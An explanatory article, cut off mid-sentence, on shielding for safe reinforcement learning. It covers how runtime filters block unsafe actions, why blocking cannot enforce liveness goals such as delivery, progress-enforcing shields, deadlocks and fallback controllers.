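# Enforcing Safety and Ensuring Practical Applicability in Reinforcement Learning

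## Reinforcement learning, shields and the two questions asked of them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers used it to build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and have since applied it to robots, self-driving cars and fusion reactors. A program can lose thousands of games of Go without harming anyone, but a machine that learns in a building full of people could injure someone by making a mistake. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to prevent such mistakes. One method, shielding, adds a component outside the learning system that blocks unsafe actions before they are carried out. Control engineers call such a component a safety filter.

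### How a robot learns from reward

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels inside an office building. At every step it is in some state, which covers its position, speed and battery charge, and whether it still carries the parcel. It chooses an action, such as speeding up, braking or turning. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, say 100 points for handing over the parcel and minus 1 for every step on the way.

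The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the present state and action alone fix these probabilities, so the longer history adds nothing. The return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting less:

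$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery worth 100 points counts for about 60 if it comes after 50 steps and about 37 after 100, so faster deliveries give a higher return. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and in deep RL that rule is a neural network. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

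At the start, the robot knows neither $P$ nor the rewards, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Many algorithms pick these actions partly at random. Exploration is dangerous because an ordinary learner finds out that the staircase is bad by driving down it, probably more than once.

### Three families of safe reinforcement learning

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article by Bettina Könighofer, Roderick Bloem and colleagues, sorts ways of making an agent safer into three categories: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking unsafe actions at runtime.

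Reshaping the reward is the simplest method. The designer subtracts points for collisions and leaves the rest to learning. However, the policy with the highest return may still risk a collision if the reward for doing so exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a shortcut through a crowded lobby saves the robot 3 steps, worth 3 points, and carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision with a penalty of 50 points. The expected penalty is 1 point, so (leaving discounting aside) the best policy takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 200 points raises the expected penalty to 4, and the best policy then avoids this shortcut, but it would still take one that saves the same 3 steps with a 1 per cent chance of collision.

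The second family keeps harm out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the cumulative reward of policy $\pi$, $C^k(\pi)$ the cost it runs up under constraint $k$, and $V_k$ the limit. This is cleaner, since nobody has to guess how many points a collision is worth. But the limit commonly applies to an expected cost. A limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery allows one collision in every hundred deliveries. It may also bind only the policy that comes out at the end: Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors list several methods that break the constraints during training and still produce a trained policy that respects them. For the common Lagrangian methods, which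 turn the limit into an adjustable penalty, *ProSh* (2025) denies even that much, since they converge toward a safe policy without any formal guarantee for the result.

Blocking works differently because a shield checks each action against knowledge that its builders put in beforehand, not against what the robot has learned so far. It can therefore block actions on the first day of training as well as on the last. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains that exploration can avoid every undesirable state only with outside knowledge. Without such knowledge, a robot can learn about stairs only by encountering them.

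The families overlap more than this division suggests. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, points out that some constrained methods also keep exploration safe, and Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors mention that learners with a safety layer inside the neural network finished training without any violations. Still, the third family is defined by its aim of ruling out violations during learning, which is optional in the second.

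### Which actions are unsafe

A shield that blocked only the action immediately before a crash would usually act too late. For example, a robot is driving down a corridor that ends at a staircase. At each step it can raise its speed by one, hold it, or cut it by one, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. From speed $v$, full braking carries it another $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ cells before it stops. The robot is now at speed 3 with 8 free cells ahead.

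| Action | New speed | Free cells left after the move | Cells needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 4 | 4 | 6 | unsafe |
| Hold | 3 | 5 | 3 | safe |
| Brake | 2 | 6 | 1 | safe |

After speeding up, the robot is undamaged and has four clear cells in front of it, but even with full braking it goes over the edge two steps later.

The safe set contains the states from which the system can avoid failure forever, whatever the environment does. In the corridor, these are the states with at least $v(v-1)/2$ free cells. An action is safe if every state it can lead to is in the safe set, and unsafe otherwise. Researchers also call the safe set the winning region, because the standard way to compute it treats the task as a game between the system and an environment that plays against it. The algorithm works backwards from the failure states, which it marks as dangerous. It then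 marks every state in which, whatever action the system takes, the environment has a reply that leads to a dangerous state. It repeats this step until it finds no new dangerous states, and the unmarked states form the safe set. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the running time grows linearly with the size of the game graph.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and the outflow is always between 0 and 1 litre per second. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting must stay in place for at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, where less than 7 litres of room remains, because 6 litres can flow in during those three seconds and there may be no outflow.

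All of this depends on the model. The tank's shield is correct if the inflow never exceeds 2 litres per second. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise gives a strict guarantee throughout the learning phase for finite MDPs with known safety dynamics. Assuming the worst case can also make a shield too restrictive. If the model allows the robot's brakes to fail at every step, no moving state in the corridor is safe, and a correct shield will never let the robot start.

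### Before the choice and after it

A shield can sit in either of two places, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) gives compact formulas for both. The formulas start from the risk of an action, which is the probability of a violation if the system takes that action now and then behaves as safely as it can. In the corridor, speeding up has a risk of 1, while holding or braking has a risk of 0. With wind, wet floors or people nearby, the risk will lie somewhere in between, and the designer sets a threshold $\delta$.

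A shield before the choice (a pre-shield, or preemptive shield) hands the policy a list of allowed actions:

$$\sigma_{pre}(s) = \{a \in A(s) \mid risk(s,a) \le \delta\}$$

The robot at speed 3 receives the list "hold, brake" and picks from it. A shield after the choice (a post-shield, or post-posed shield) lets the policy propose anything and steps in only when it has to:

$$\sigma_{post}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } risk(s,a) \le \delta \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

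The function $f$ supplies the replacement, which can be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy output a ranked list of actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one.

A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and several popular algorithms have versions that do this. With a pre-shield, the policy still chooses the final action. A post-shield places no requirements on the learning algorithm, so engineers can add it to a policy that has already been trained.

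When a post-shield replaces an action during learning, the algorithm must decide which action to credit with the reward that follows. Suppose the policy proposes speeding up toward the stairs and the shield makes the robot brake instead. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The algorithm can punish the rejected proposal, so that the robot learns to avoid it without ever having tried it. Or it can credit the rejected proposal with the reward that braking earned. In that case, the robot may keep proposing to speed up indefinitely, since the shield replaces the proposal with braking every time. Neither option guarantees a final policy free of unsafe proposals, so the shield has to stay on after training.

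Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem with a policy that relies on its shield in this way, but Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) do in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They note that designers often wrap a learned controller in a safety watchdog, and they want the controller itself to account for the constraints, because otherwise it can settle into a degenerate solution that relies entirely on the watchdog for safety. Recent robotics work partly addresses this concern. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots compete in a touchdown game under a post-shield that passes safe actions through unchanged. When an action is unsafe, the shield searches for the nearest action that a learned safety estimate certifies, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. The same filter runs in training and deployment, so the policy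 learns from the effects of each override and comes to favor tactics that avoid unnecessary ones. The disagreement matters for any policy that might later run without its shield.

### Enforcing safety and ensuring applicability

So far the only question has been whether the robot stays safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone who wants RL adopted in practice has to "look beyond enforcing safety" and make sure that the method is also applicable and performs well. They study robots that see only part of their surroundings, and they report experiments in which a well-integrated shield improved learning as well as safety.

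Their formal problem statement includes both demands. Let $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ be the policies that a learner goes through during training, and $\varphi$ the safety constraint. Every policy must satisfy $\varphi$, and the last one, $\pi_n$, must also maximise the expected return. Safety is thus required without exception throughout training, while the demand for return applies only to the final policy and is a matter of degree. Carr and colleagues add that the constraint may reduce the return, since the system has to obey it while collecting rewards.

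A method can be safe but completely impractical, or the reverse, and a single score for "safe RL" hides which requirement it failed. A delivery robot that never leaves its charging station will not hit anyone or fall down any stairs, but it will not deliver any parcels. Delivery is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and banning bad actions does not by itself ensure it. Conversely, a fast robot can have an excellent average return and still injure someone twice a year.

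The wider demand is older than the paper by Carr and colleagues. In 2019 Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester drew up a list of nine challenges to explain why RL did so well in simulation and spread so slowly outside it:

1. training from fixed logs that some earlier controller left behind
2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. large, continuous state and action spaces
4. safety constraints that the system should never, or at least rarely, violate
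5. tasks that the system observes only in part, or that change over time
6. reward functions that nobody has fully specified, or that mix several goals
7. operators who want policies and actions they can understand
8. decisions in real time, at the pace of the control loop
9. long or unknown delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

Safety is fourth of the nine challenges, and it stayed fourth when the 2020 paper reordered the others. A shield that fully meets this challenge still leaves the other eight, and it may well make some of them harder, because it has to compute its own decision within the control loop and operators have to understand its overrides as well.

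Parts of the list are now dated. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes two systems that keep learning in daily use. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a round of deployment and data collection in 1.5 to 2 hours. Lyft's system for matching drivers to riders brought in more than $30 million of additional revenue a year. In both, a wrong action leads to a rejected suggestion or a longer wait, which is less serious than a robot's mistake on a staircase. *Position* also reports that most deployed RL systems still train first and then stop learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) names scarce exploration data and changing deployment environments as central difficulties, both recognisable from the old list, and *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) finds that current benchmarks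 often omit such difficulties. Pranger and Könighofer describe shielding as well established in theory but little used in RL, which they attribute to missing tools and the effort of building models.

The applicability of a shielded system depends on six criteria. The first is task completion, such as delivering a parcel. The second is that the robot always has an acceptable action available, even when a door closes behind it or a sensor fails. The third is permissiveness, the share of truly safe behaviour that the shield allows. A shield that forbids a robot to pass anyone in a corridor has low permissiveness. The fourth is performance, which covers the robot's final return and the training needed to reach it. The fifth is the engineering effort of modelling the building, computing the shield and updating both when someone moves a wall. The sixth is acceptance by the people who own and run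 the system. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, engineers have to explain the algorithm's actions well enough that these people are confident deploying it.

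## Why blocking unsafe actions does not get the task done

A shield that only blocks unsafe actions cannot make an idle delivery robot leave its charging station, however much the shield is improved. This is because "never hit anyone" and "deliver the parcel" are logically different kinds of requirements, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport first described in 1977 as safety and liveness.

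### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of runs that meet some requirement. For example, "never hit anyone" is the set of runs without a collision.

If a run breaks a safety property, it does so at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Formally, $P$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

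$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the part of the run up to step $i$, and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. If the robot hits someone at step 40, the run violates the property whatever the robot does next.

With a liveness property, no finite stretch is ever beyond repair. For every finite run $\alpha$ there is a continuation that meets the requirement:

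$$\forall \alpha \;\exists \beta : \; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"Eventually deliver the parcel" is a liveness property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because a robot that has idled for ten hours could still deliver the parcel in the eleventh. A requirement to keep making deliveries forever is also a liveness property, although no single delivery fulfils it.

The definition counts every sequence of states that someone could write down, even if the robot could not produce it. A robot with a dead battery cannot deliver a parcel, but the definition still counts a sequence in which the battery dies and the parcel arrives. Once engineers add a model of what the system can do, some finite sequences make delivery impossible, and a shield can prevent them.

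Most real requirements combine both kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Take $P$ to be "deliver the parcel and never hit anyone". The proof starts with the smallest safety property that contains $P$, written $\bar P$. A finite run can still be extended to a run in $P$ as long as it contains no collision, so $\bar P$ is "never hit anyone". The liveness part consists of all runs except those that lie in $\bar P$ but not in $P$:

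$$L = \neg(\bar P \setminus P)$$

This removes the runs in which the robot hits nobody and delivers nothing. The remaining runs satisfy "eventually deliver the parcel or hit someone". This property allows collisions, but $\bar P$ already excludes them, so requiring both gives exactly $P$.

$L$ is always a liveness property. Suppose instead that some finite run had no continuation in $L$. All its continuations would then lie in $\bar P$ but outside $P$. Removing them from $\bar P$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains $P$, which contradicts $\bar P$ being the smallest.

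An algorithm can also carry out this split if the requirement is written as a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite runs. Manolios and Trefler recount this later result by the same two researchers, in which the algorithm produces one automaton for the safety part and one for the liveness part.

### Why a shield never objects to idling

The case against relying on blocking alone has three premises and a conclusion:

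1. A robot is worth deploying only if it eventually does its task.
2. However long the robot has idled, it could still do the task afterwards.
3. A mechanism that only blocks unsafe actions intervenes only when the next action would violate its requirement or make a violation unavoidable.
4. Idling therefore never triggers the mechanism, and the robot can idle forever.

The second premise is the definition of liveness applied to a robot that is not in a dead end. The third describes shields like the one in the corridor. A policy that brakes to a standstill there and stays put never proposes a forbidden action. Adding more shields does not help, because several safety requirements combined still form a safety requirement.

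Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that security monitors can enforce only safety properties if they work under three restrictions. These monitors, such as firewalls and parts of operating systems, watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. The first restriction is that a monitor judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs. The second is that it cannot let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that the program will make up for it later, since the program might stop at that point. The third is that if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

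One of his examples is an online seller. A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. A seller who takes the money and then does nothing obeys this rule. The monitor cannot enforce the stronger rule that everyone who pays gets the service, because however long a customer has waited, the seller could still provide the service later.

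Shields differ from these monitors in two ways. First, they usually replace an action instead of stopping the system, but Schneider also considered monitors that let the program substitute another step and found that they enforce no additional rules. Second, and more importantly, his monitors observe only the program's steps, while a shield also contains a model of what could happen next. Schneider excluded mechanisms with such knowledge and left open how much power it gives them, so his theorem does not cover every shield. The argument from idling still applies to them. A model allows a shield to block actions that lead into a dead end, but a shield that acts only against violations will not block another idle step as long as the delivery remains possible afterward.

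### Setting a deadline

A customer who orders lunch wants it within 30 minutes, not just eventually. Adding this deadline makes the goal a safety property, because once 30 minutes pass without a delivery, the run has failed and a later delivery cannot change that. It may therefore seem that a shield could enforce the deadline like any other safety property.

Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property, but his monitors cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after they stop the program. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the count reaches the limit. That satisfies the rule, but the person waiting still doesn't get the resource.

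A shield can do better if it intervenes long before the deadline. Suppose the robot is 10 cells from the recipient, can either move one cell or wait at each step, and has 14 steps left. It can still arrive in time as long as it has at least as many steps left as cells to cross, so the shield permits four waits. After the fourth, the shield allows only forward moves and so determines everything the robot does from then on. To build this shield, the engineers had to work out how to reach the recipient from every cell with every amount of remaining time, which amounts to solving the delivery task. Carr and colleagues mention that shields of this type exist for goals with a limit on steps or cost, and that they guarantee arrival within a finite number of steps.

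The guarantee is also easy to lose. If the model allows a person to stand in the corridor indefinitely, a shield that plans for the worst case cannot guarantee that the robot will arrive from any starting state. Engineers then have to assume something about how people behave, or settle for a high probability of arriving on time.

### Letting the monitor insert actions

In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that monitors can enforce more than safety if they can do more than halt a program. Their edit automata can suppress the program's actions and insert actions into its output.

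One example of a liveness property is the rule that a program which takes any action must eventually perform an audit. A finite run without an audit can still satisfy this rule by performing one later. An edit automaton enforces the rule by holding back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. Once the program performs the audit, the automaton releases everything it has stored. If the program never performs the audit, the automaton releases nothing, and a run with no actions satisfies the rule.

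An edit automaton can enforce a requirement only if doing nothing fulfils it, so it cannot enforce "deliver a parcel". The requirement "anyone who picks up a parcel eventually delivers it" meets this condition, but only because a robot that never picks up a parcel complies.

The requirements that edit automata can enforce are, apart from a corner case, the infinite renewal properties. For every infinite run $\sigma$, such a property satisfies

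$$\sigma \in P \iff \text{infinitely many finite beginnings of } \sigma \text{ are in } P$$

The rule that a robot must deliver every parcel it picks up has this form if the robot carries one parcel at a time, since each delivery completes another valid beginning. If the robot can carry two, the rule no longer has this form, because the robot might pick up a second parcel before delivering the first, a third before delivering the second, and so on forever. It would eventually deliver every parcel, but after the first pick-up it would always have one left to deliver. Ligatti and colleagues make this observation about programs that open and close computer resources, and conclude that edit automata can enforce the rule only when there is a single resource.

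Holding back a robot's actions is hard because what it observes next can depend on them. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. Similarly, the robot's camera shows the next corridor only after the robot has driven there.

The corner case is closer to what a delivery robot would need. If only one valid continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, the monitor may ignore the program and insert all the remaining actions. But to insert a delivery, the monitor has to plan the route and operate the door, so engineers who build it have to write a second delivery controller.

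### Trying every allowed action

Carr and colleagues design shields for reach-avoid requirements, under which a robot must never enter a forbidden state and must reach a goal state with probability one. The shield only blocks actions, including those that lead into dead ends, so it cannot force the robot to visit the goal. Whether the robot gets there depends on its policy. A robot that acts partly at random, for example, will eventually leave its charging station. Carr and colleagues call a policy fair if, in every state it visits infinitely often, it also takes every allowed action infinitely often. Their Theorem 3 guarantees that every fair policy that obeys the shield meets the whole requirement, including reaching the goal.

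Because the shield keeps the robot out of dead ends, some sequence of allowed actions always leads to the goal with positive probability. If a random policy has at least a probability $p$ of reaching the goal within $n$ steps, wherever it starts, then the probability that it has not reached the goal after $kn$ steps is at most $(1-p)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows.

As Carr and colleagues point out, the theorem sets no upper limit on the number of steps. For example, the robot might be in a building where it has to choose correctly between two directions at 20 junctions in a row, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. If it chooses at random, it succeeds once in about a million attempts, which takes two years on average at one attempt a minute.

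Their experiments contain a milder case. In a task called Evade, a robot on a 6-by-6 grid has to reach an exit while a faster robot chases it. It can see only two cells away, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. Without a shield, a random policy reached the exit in about 1 per cent of attempts. With a shield to prevent collisions, the success rate rose to only 8 per cent, even though the theorem guarantees that the robot would arrive if it had unlimited time.

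A trained policy may not satisfy the condition of Theorem 3. Learners usually become less random as they improve, and many finished policies always choose the same action in a given state. If that action is to wait, the theorem does not guarantee that the robot will move.

Carr and colleagues observed such a policy in another task, Avoid, where a robot has to cross a grid without getting caught by patrols. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, getting caught loses 1,000, and each step loses 1. An unshielded learner settled in a corner that the patrols could not reach and did not try to reach the goal. Its average return was −100, the penalty for 100 steps of waiting, while the best possible policy earned +991.

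The rewards explain why a learner might get stuck there. Suppose every attempt to cross ends either at the goal or in capture, and ignore the step penalties. If the robot succeeds with probability $q$, an attempt averages $1000q - 1000(1-q)$ points, which beats the −100 for hiding only if $q$ is above 0.45. Until the robot succeeds that often, hiding scores higher, and a robot that hides gets no practice at crossing.

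A shield changes this calculation by ruling out capture, so a failed attempt leaves the robot no worse off than waiting in the corner. But the shield would not have made it leave the corner, because the robot's policy was already perfectly safe and there was nothing to correct.

### Deciding when to step in

To avoid leaving progress to chance, engineers can build a shield that also intervenes when the system stops making progress. Such a shield needs a rule for when to intervene. A safety shield can wait until the last step at which the system can still avoid a violation, but a lack of progress has no such deadline. If a robot has been standing in front of a door for ten seconds, its policy may be stuck, or it may be letting someone through and about to drive on. An override would be premature in the second case, and in the first the shield could always wait another second without making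 the delivery impossible.

One solution is to put a price on both mistakes. Könighofer (2019), in *Shield Synthesis for AI*, describes a learned traffic-light controller that minimises total waiting time. It can do well on that measure and never give a green light to a small farm road. Her shields assign one cost to poor behaviour and another to interference. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), where a local shield can overwrite the commands of the controller at a single junction, the simplest interference cost is 1 for every changed action and 0 for every unchanged one. *TEMPEST* (2021), a software tool that computes shields, combines the two costs into one and minimises its long-run average. With a weight $w$ on interference, such an objective could look like this:

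$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big( c_1(t) + w\, c_2(t) \big)$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of poor performance, such as the number of waiting cars, and $c_2$ is the cost of interference.

An example shows how the prices determine the timing. Suppose cars arrive on the farm road at random, one every 10 seconds on average. Each override lets all of them through, costs the drivers on the main road 60 seconds of waiting in total, and adds an interference charge of 20. If the shield steps in every $T$ seconds, the cars on the farm road wait $0.05\,T^2$ seconds in total between two overrides. The average cost per second is

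$$0.05\,T + \frac{80}{T}$$

which is lowest at $T = 40$. If the designer raises the interference charge from 20 to 260, the best interval doubles to 80 seconds. Whether an override after 50 seconds is premature thus depends on a number that somebody has to choose.

An average over an infinite run also can't measure the length of a single finite delay. Suppose one car arrives on the farm road one night and no other car ever follows. If the light never changes, the car adds to the cost forever, so the best shield eventually lets it through. But a one-minute wait and a one-week wait both average out to zero over an infinite run, so the objective does not distinguish between them. For events that happen only once, the designer still needs a deadline or a discount on later costs.

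Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, let the shield count missed opportunities instead. Their shields, called STARs, work on policies that choose actions with certain probabilities, and they change these probabilities while the system runs. To build one, an algorithm needs a graph of the possible transitions, but neither their probabilities nor the rewards. From this graph and the requirement it computes a template with three kinds of rules:

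- The system must never take an unsafe action.
- The system must eventually stop taking certain other actions, for example driving back into a wing of the building where it has no more deliveries.
- If the system keeps returning to states where it could make progress, it must keep taking one of the actions that bring progress.

For the third kind of rule, the shield counts how often the system has had the chance to make progress since it last did so. Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the policy gives to an action $a$. The shield changes it to

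$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe} \\ \mu(a) - \gamma \cdot (\text{times taken so far}) & \text{if the system must eventually stop taking } a \\ \mu(a) + \gamma \cdot (\text{missed chances}) & \text{if } a \text{ brings progress} \end{cases}$$

and leaves the other actions as they are. It then rescales the values so that they add up to 1, sets every probability at or below a small threshold $\theta$ to zero, and rescales again. The parameter $\gamma$ (not the discount factor, for which researchers use the same letter) controls how strongly the shield enforces progress.

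Suppose the robot at its charging station stays with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1, and $\theta$ is 0.05. The shield changes the probability of leaving as follows:

| Missed chances | Leaves, with $\gamma = 0.1$ | Leaves, with $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 55% |
| 10 | 55% | 92% |
| 17 | 67% | 100% |
| 170 | 100% | 100% |

With either setting, the robot has to leave after a fixed number of missed chances, a limit the fairness theorem could not provide. Anand and colleagues prove that a system under such a shield meets its full requirement if it starts in a state from which it can do so. This holds for every run if the algorithm models the environment as an opponent, and with probability one if it models the environment as random.

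Anand and colleagues also prove that the interference can be as small as the designer likes. For runs of any given length, a small enough $\gamma$ and $\theta$ keep the probability of every still acceptable course of events from falling by more than a chosen margin. The discounted return also stays within a chosen margin of the original if the requirement can be met from every state. However, a shield that interferes less takes longer to enforce the requirement. They note that an operator can exploit this when rewards are discounted, by having the shield interfere very little at the beginning, when rewards count most, and enforce the requirement afterwards. The formal requirement allows this because "eventually" sets no deadline, but the delay would be unacceptable to someone waiting for a parcel. More usefully, an operator can raise $\gamma$ when a robot's battery runs low, so that it heads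 for the charger without delay.

Anand and colleagues tested the method on 383 randomly generated grids, between 5 and 13 cells wide. A robot first learned to maximise its average reward, and then had to keep visiting a target region as well. For comparison, they made the learned policy more random, which also guarantees that the robot keeps visiting the region. Over 100,000 steps, the robots with STARs visited the region far more often than the randomised robots for a similar reward. The randomised robots visited it very rarely at best. The farther the target region was from the rewards, the more reward the robot lost for each increase in visits.

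A second test used a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. A safety shield can prevent crashes but not a soft landing in the wrong place, so Anand and colleagues added the requirement to land on the pad. They published recordings of the result but no success rates. They also could not compare STARs with the most similar earlier shields, because they could not access the software. The proofs are therefore stronger than the experiments, but they depend on a correct transition graph. If the graph shows a locked door as open, the shield may keep pushing the robot towards it.

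## When no safe action is left or stopping is itself harmful

A robot can get stuck even if its map shows every locked door correctly. It may be in a dead end, in a deadlock or outside the safe set. These situations need different remedies, though an onlooker can easily confuse them.

| Situation | Example | Can the robot be sure of avoiding harm? | Can it still finish the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
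| Dead end | The battery is empty halfway to the recipient | yes | no |
| Deadlock | Two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and their shields forbid both to drive on | yes | yes, if one of them backs up |
| Outside the safe set | The robot is moving too fast to stop before it reaches a person | no | yes, if the person steps aside |

The robot has to avoid dead ends, because no later action can undo them. If it is deadlocked, it needs a way to start moving again. If it is outside the safe set, it needs an emergency plan.

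### Working backwards from the crash

In the corridor with the staircase, the backward calculation finds the safe states without the stopping-distance formula $v(v-1)/2$. Suppose the top speed is 4.

Step 1 marks the states in which even braking takes the robot over the edge on its next move. At speed 3, for example, braking lowers the speed to 2 and the robot still moves 2 cells, so 0 or 1 free cells are too few. Step 2 marks the states in which braking leads to a state from step 1. At speed 3 with 2 free cells, braking leaves the robot at speed 2 with 0 free cells, which is a state from step 1. Step 3 marks the states in which braking leads to a state from step 2.

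| Speed | Free cells marked in step 1 | Added in step 2 | Added in step 3 | Safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | 0 cells |
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 cell |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none | 3 cells |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 cells |

Step 4 yields nothing new, so the calculation ends. Only braking matters here because holding or raising the speed uses more cells and leaves the robot moving faster.

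*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the environment also acts. A delivery drone next to a building can fly north or east. Flying east hits the building, and flying north is safe unless the wind pushes the drone into the wall, which it may. The calculation therefore marks the drone's position as dangerous, although the drone might well get past.

### How a shield can block every action

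Carr and colleagues warn that a shield built only from states to avoid may block all actions and cause a deadlock. Their definition of a shield shows why. They call a state winning if some policy can meet the whole requirement from there. For a robot that knows its own state, a shield $\nu$ is a list of allowed actions $\nu(s)$ for each winning state $s$, with one condition:

$$a \in \nu(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every state that } a \text{ can lead to is winning}$$

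This condition limits which actions a shield may allow but does not require it to allow any, so a shield that forbids every action is formally correct.

Choosing the requirement carelessly can have the same effect. Suppose a robot is driving away from its charger. It is 6 cells away and has 10 units of charge, and it uses 1 unit per cell and none while standing still. A shield that only prevents collisions doesn't account for the battery, so the robot can drive another 10 cells and run out of charge 16 cells from the charger.

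The engineers might then add a rule that the battery must never run empty. The robot now drives 9 more cells and has 1 unit left. Any further move would empty the battery, so the shield blocks every move. The robot stays 15 cells from the charger forever, even though it has broken no rule.

Carr and colleagues solve this problem with reach-avoid requirements. If the robot must be able to reach its charger, a state is winning only if the charge is at least the distance to the charger.

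| Further cells driven | Charge | Distance to charger | Charge to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | −2 |

The shield now stops the outward journey after 2 more cells, when charge and distance are both 8. It blocks the third cell but still allows the robot to turn around and drive home. Every winning state has such a way out by definition.

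The robot is guaranteed to arrive eventually only if the shield also permits the actions that lead to the goal. Under the definition above, a shield could allow the robot only to wait, since waiting leads to another winning state.

Real robots have less margin than the table suggests because their sensor readings are noisy. In Refuel, one of the tasks that Carr and colleagues use, a rover has to cross a grid and recharge on the way, with noisy readings of its position and battery. Their shield considers every state the rover could be in, given its observations. Suppose the delivery robot's readings of charge and distance can each be wrong by 1 and it has no other information. After one cell, it reads a charge of 9 and a distance of 7, but the true values could both be 8, so it has to turn around one cell earlier than it would with exact readings.

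Standing still also uses energy. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that driverless taxis ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock, blocking traffic for hours. A shield that assumes waiting uses no energy would have classified those cars as safe even as their batteries ran out.

### What to do when the shield says no

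As long as the model is correct, a system in the safe set always has a safe action available. But a push, a failed sensor or a wet floor that the model didn't account for can take the system out of that set. A shield that accepts small risks can do the same, for example by allowing an action with a 3 per cent chance of leading to a state with no acceptable action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends a fallback for these states, such as braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action. Engineers can also hand control to a simpler controller, for example one that drives at walking pace to the nearest parking bay. If they cannot compute a shield because no safe action exists, the article advises lowering the safety requirements where possible.

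All these fallbacks have weaknesses. Braking helps only if the robot can safely remain where it stops, and landing requires suitable ground. A simpler controller works only in the conditions its builders designed it for. Choosing the least dangerous action requires estimating the risks, and those estimates are least reliable when the robot has just entered a state that is impossible according to the model.

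A post-shield also needs a replacement action when it rejects one in ordinary operation. Many stop the robot or pick a safe action at random. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) shows how much the choice of replacement can affect task performance.

Dyna-Q is an RL algorithm that learns from real steps and from steps simulated with a model of the environment. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it corrects the estimate:

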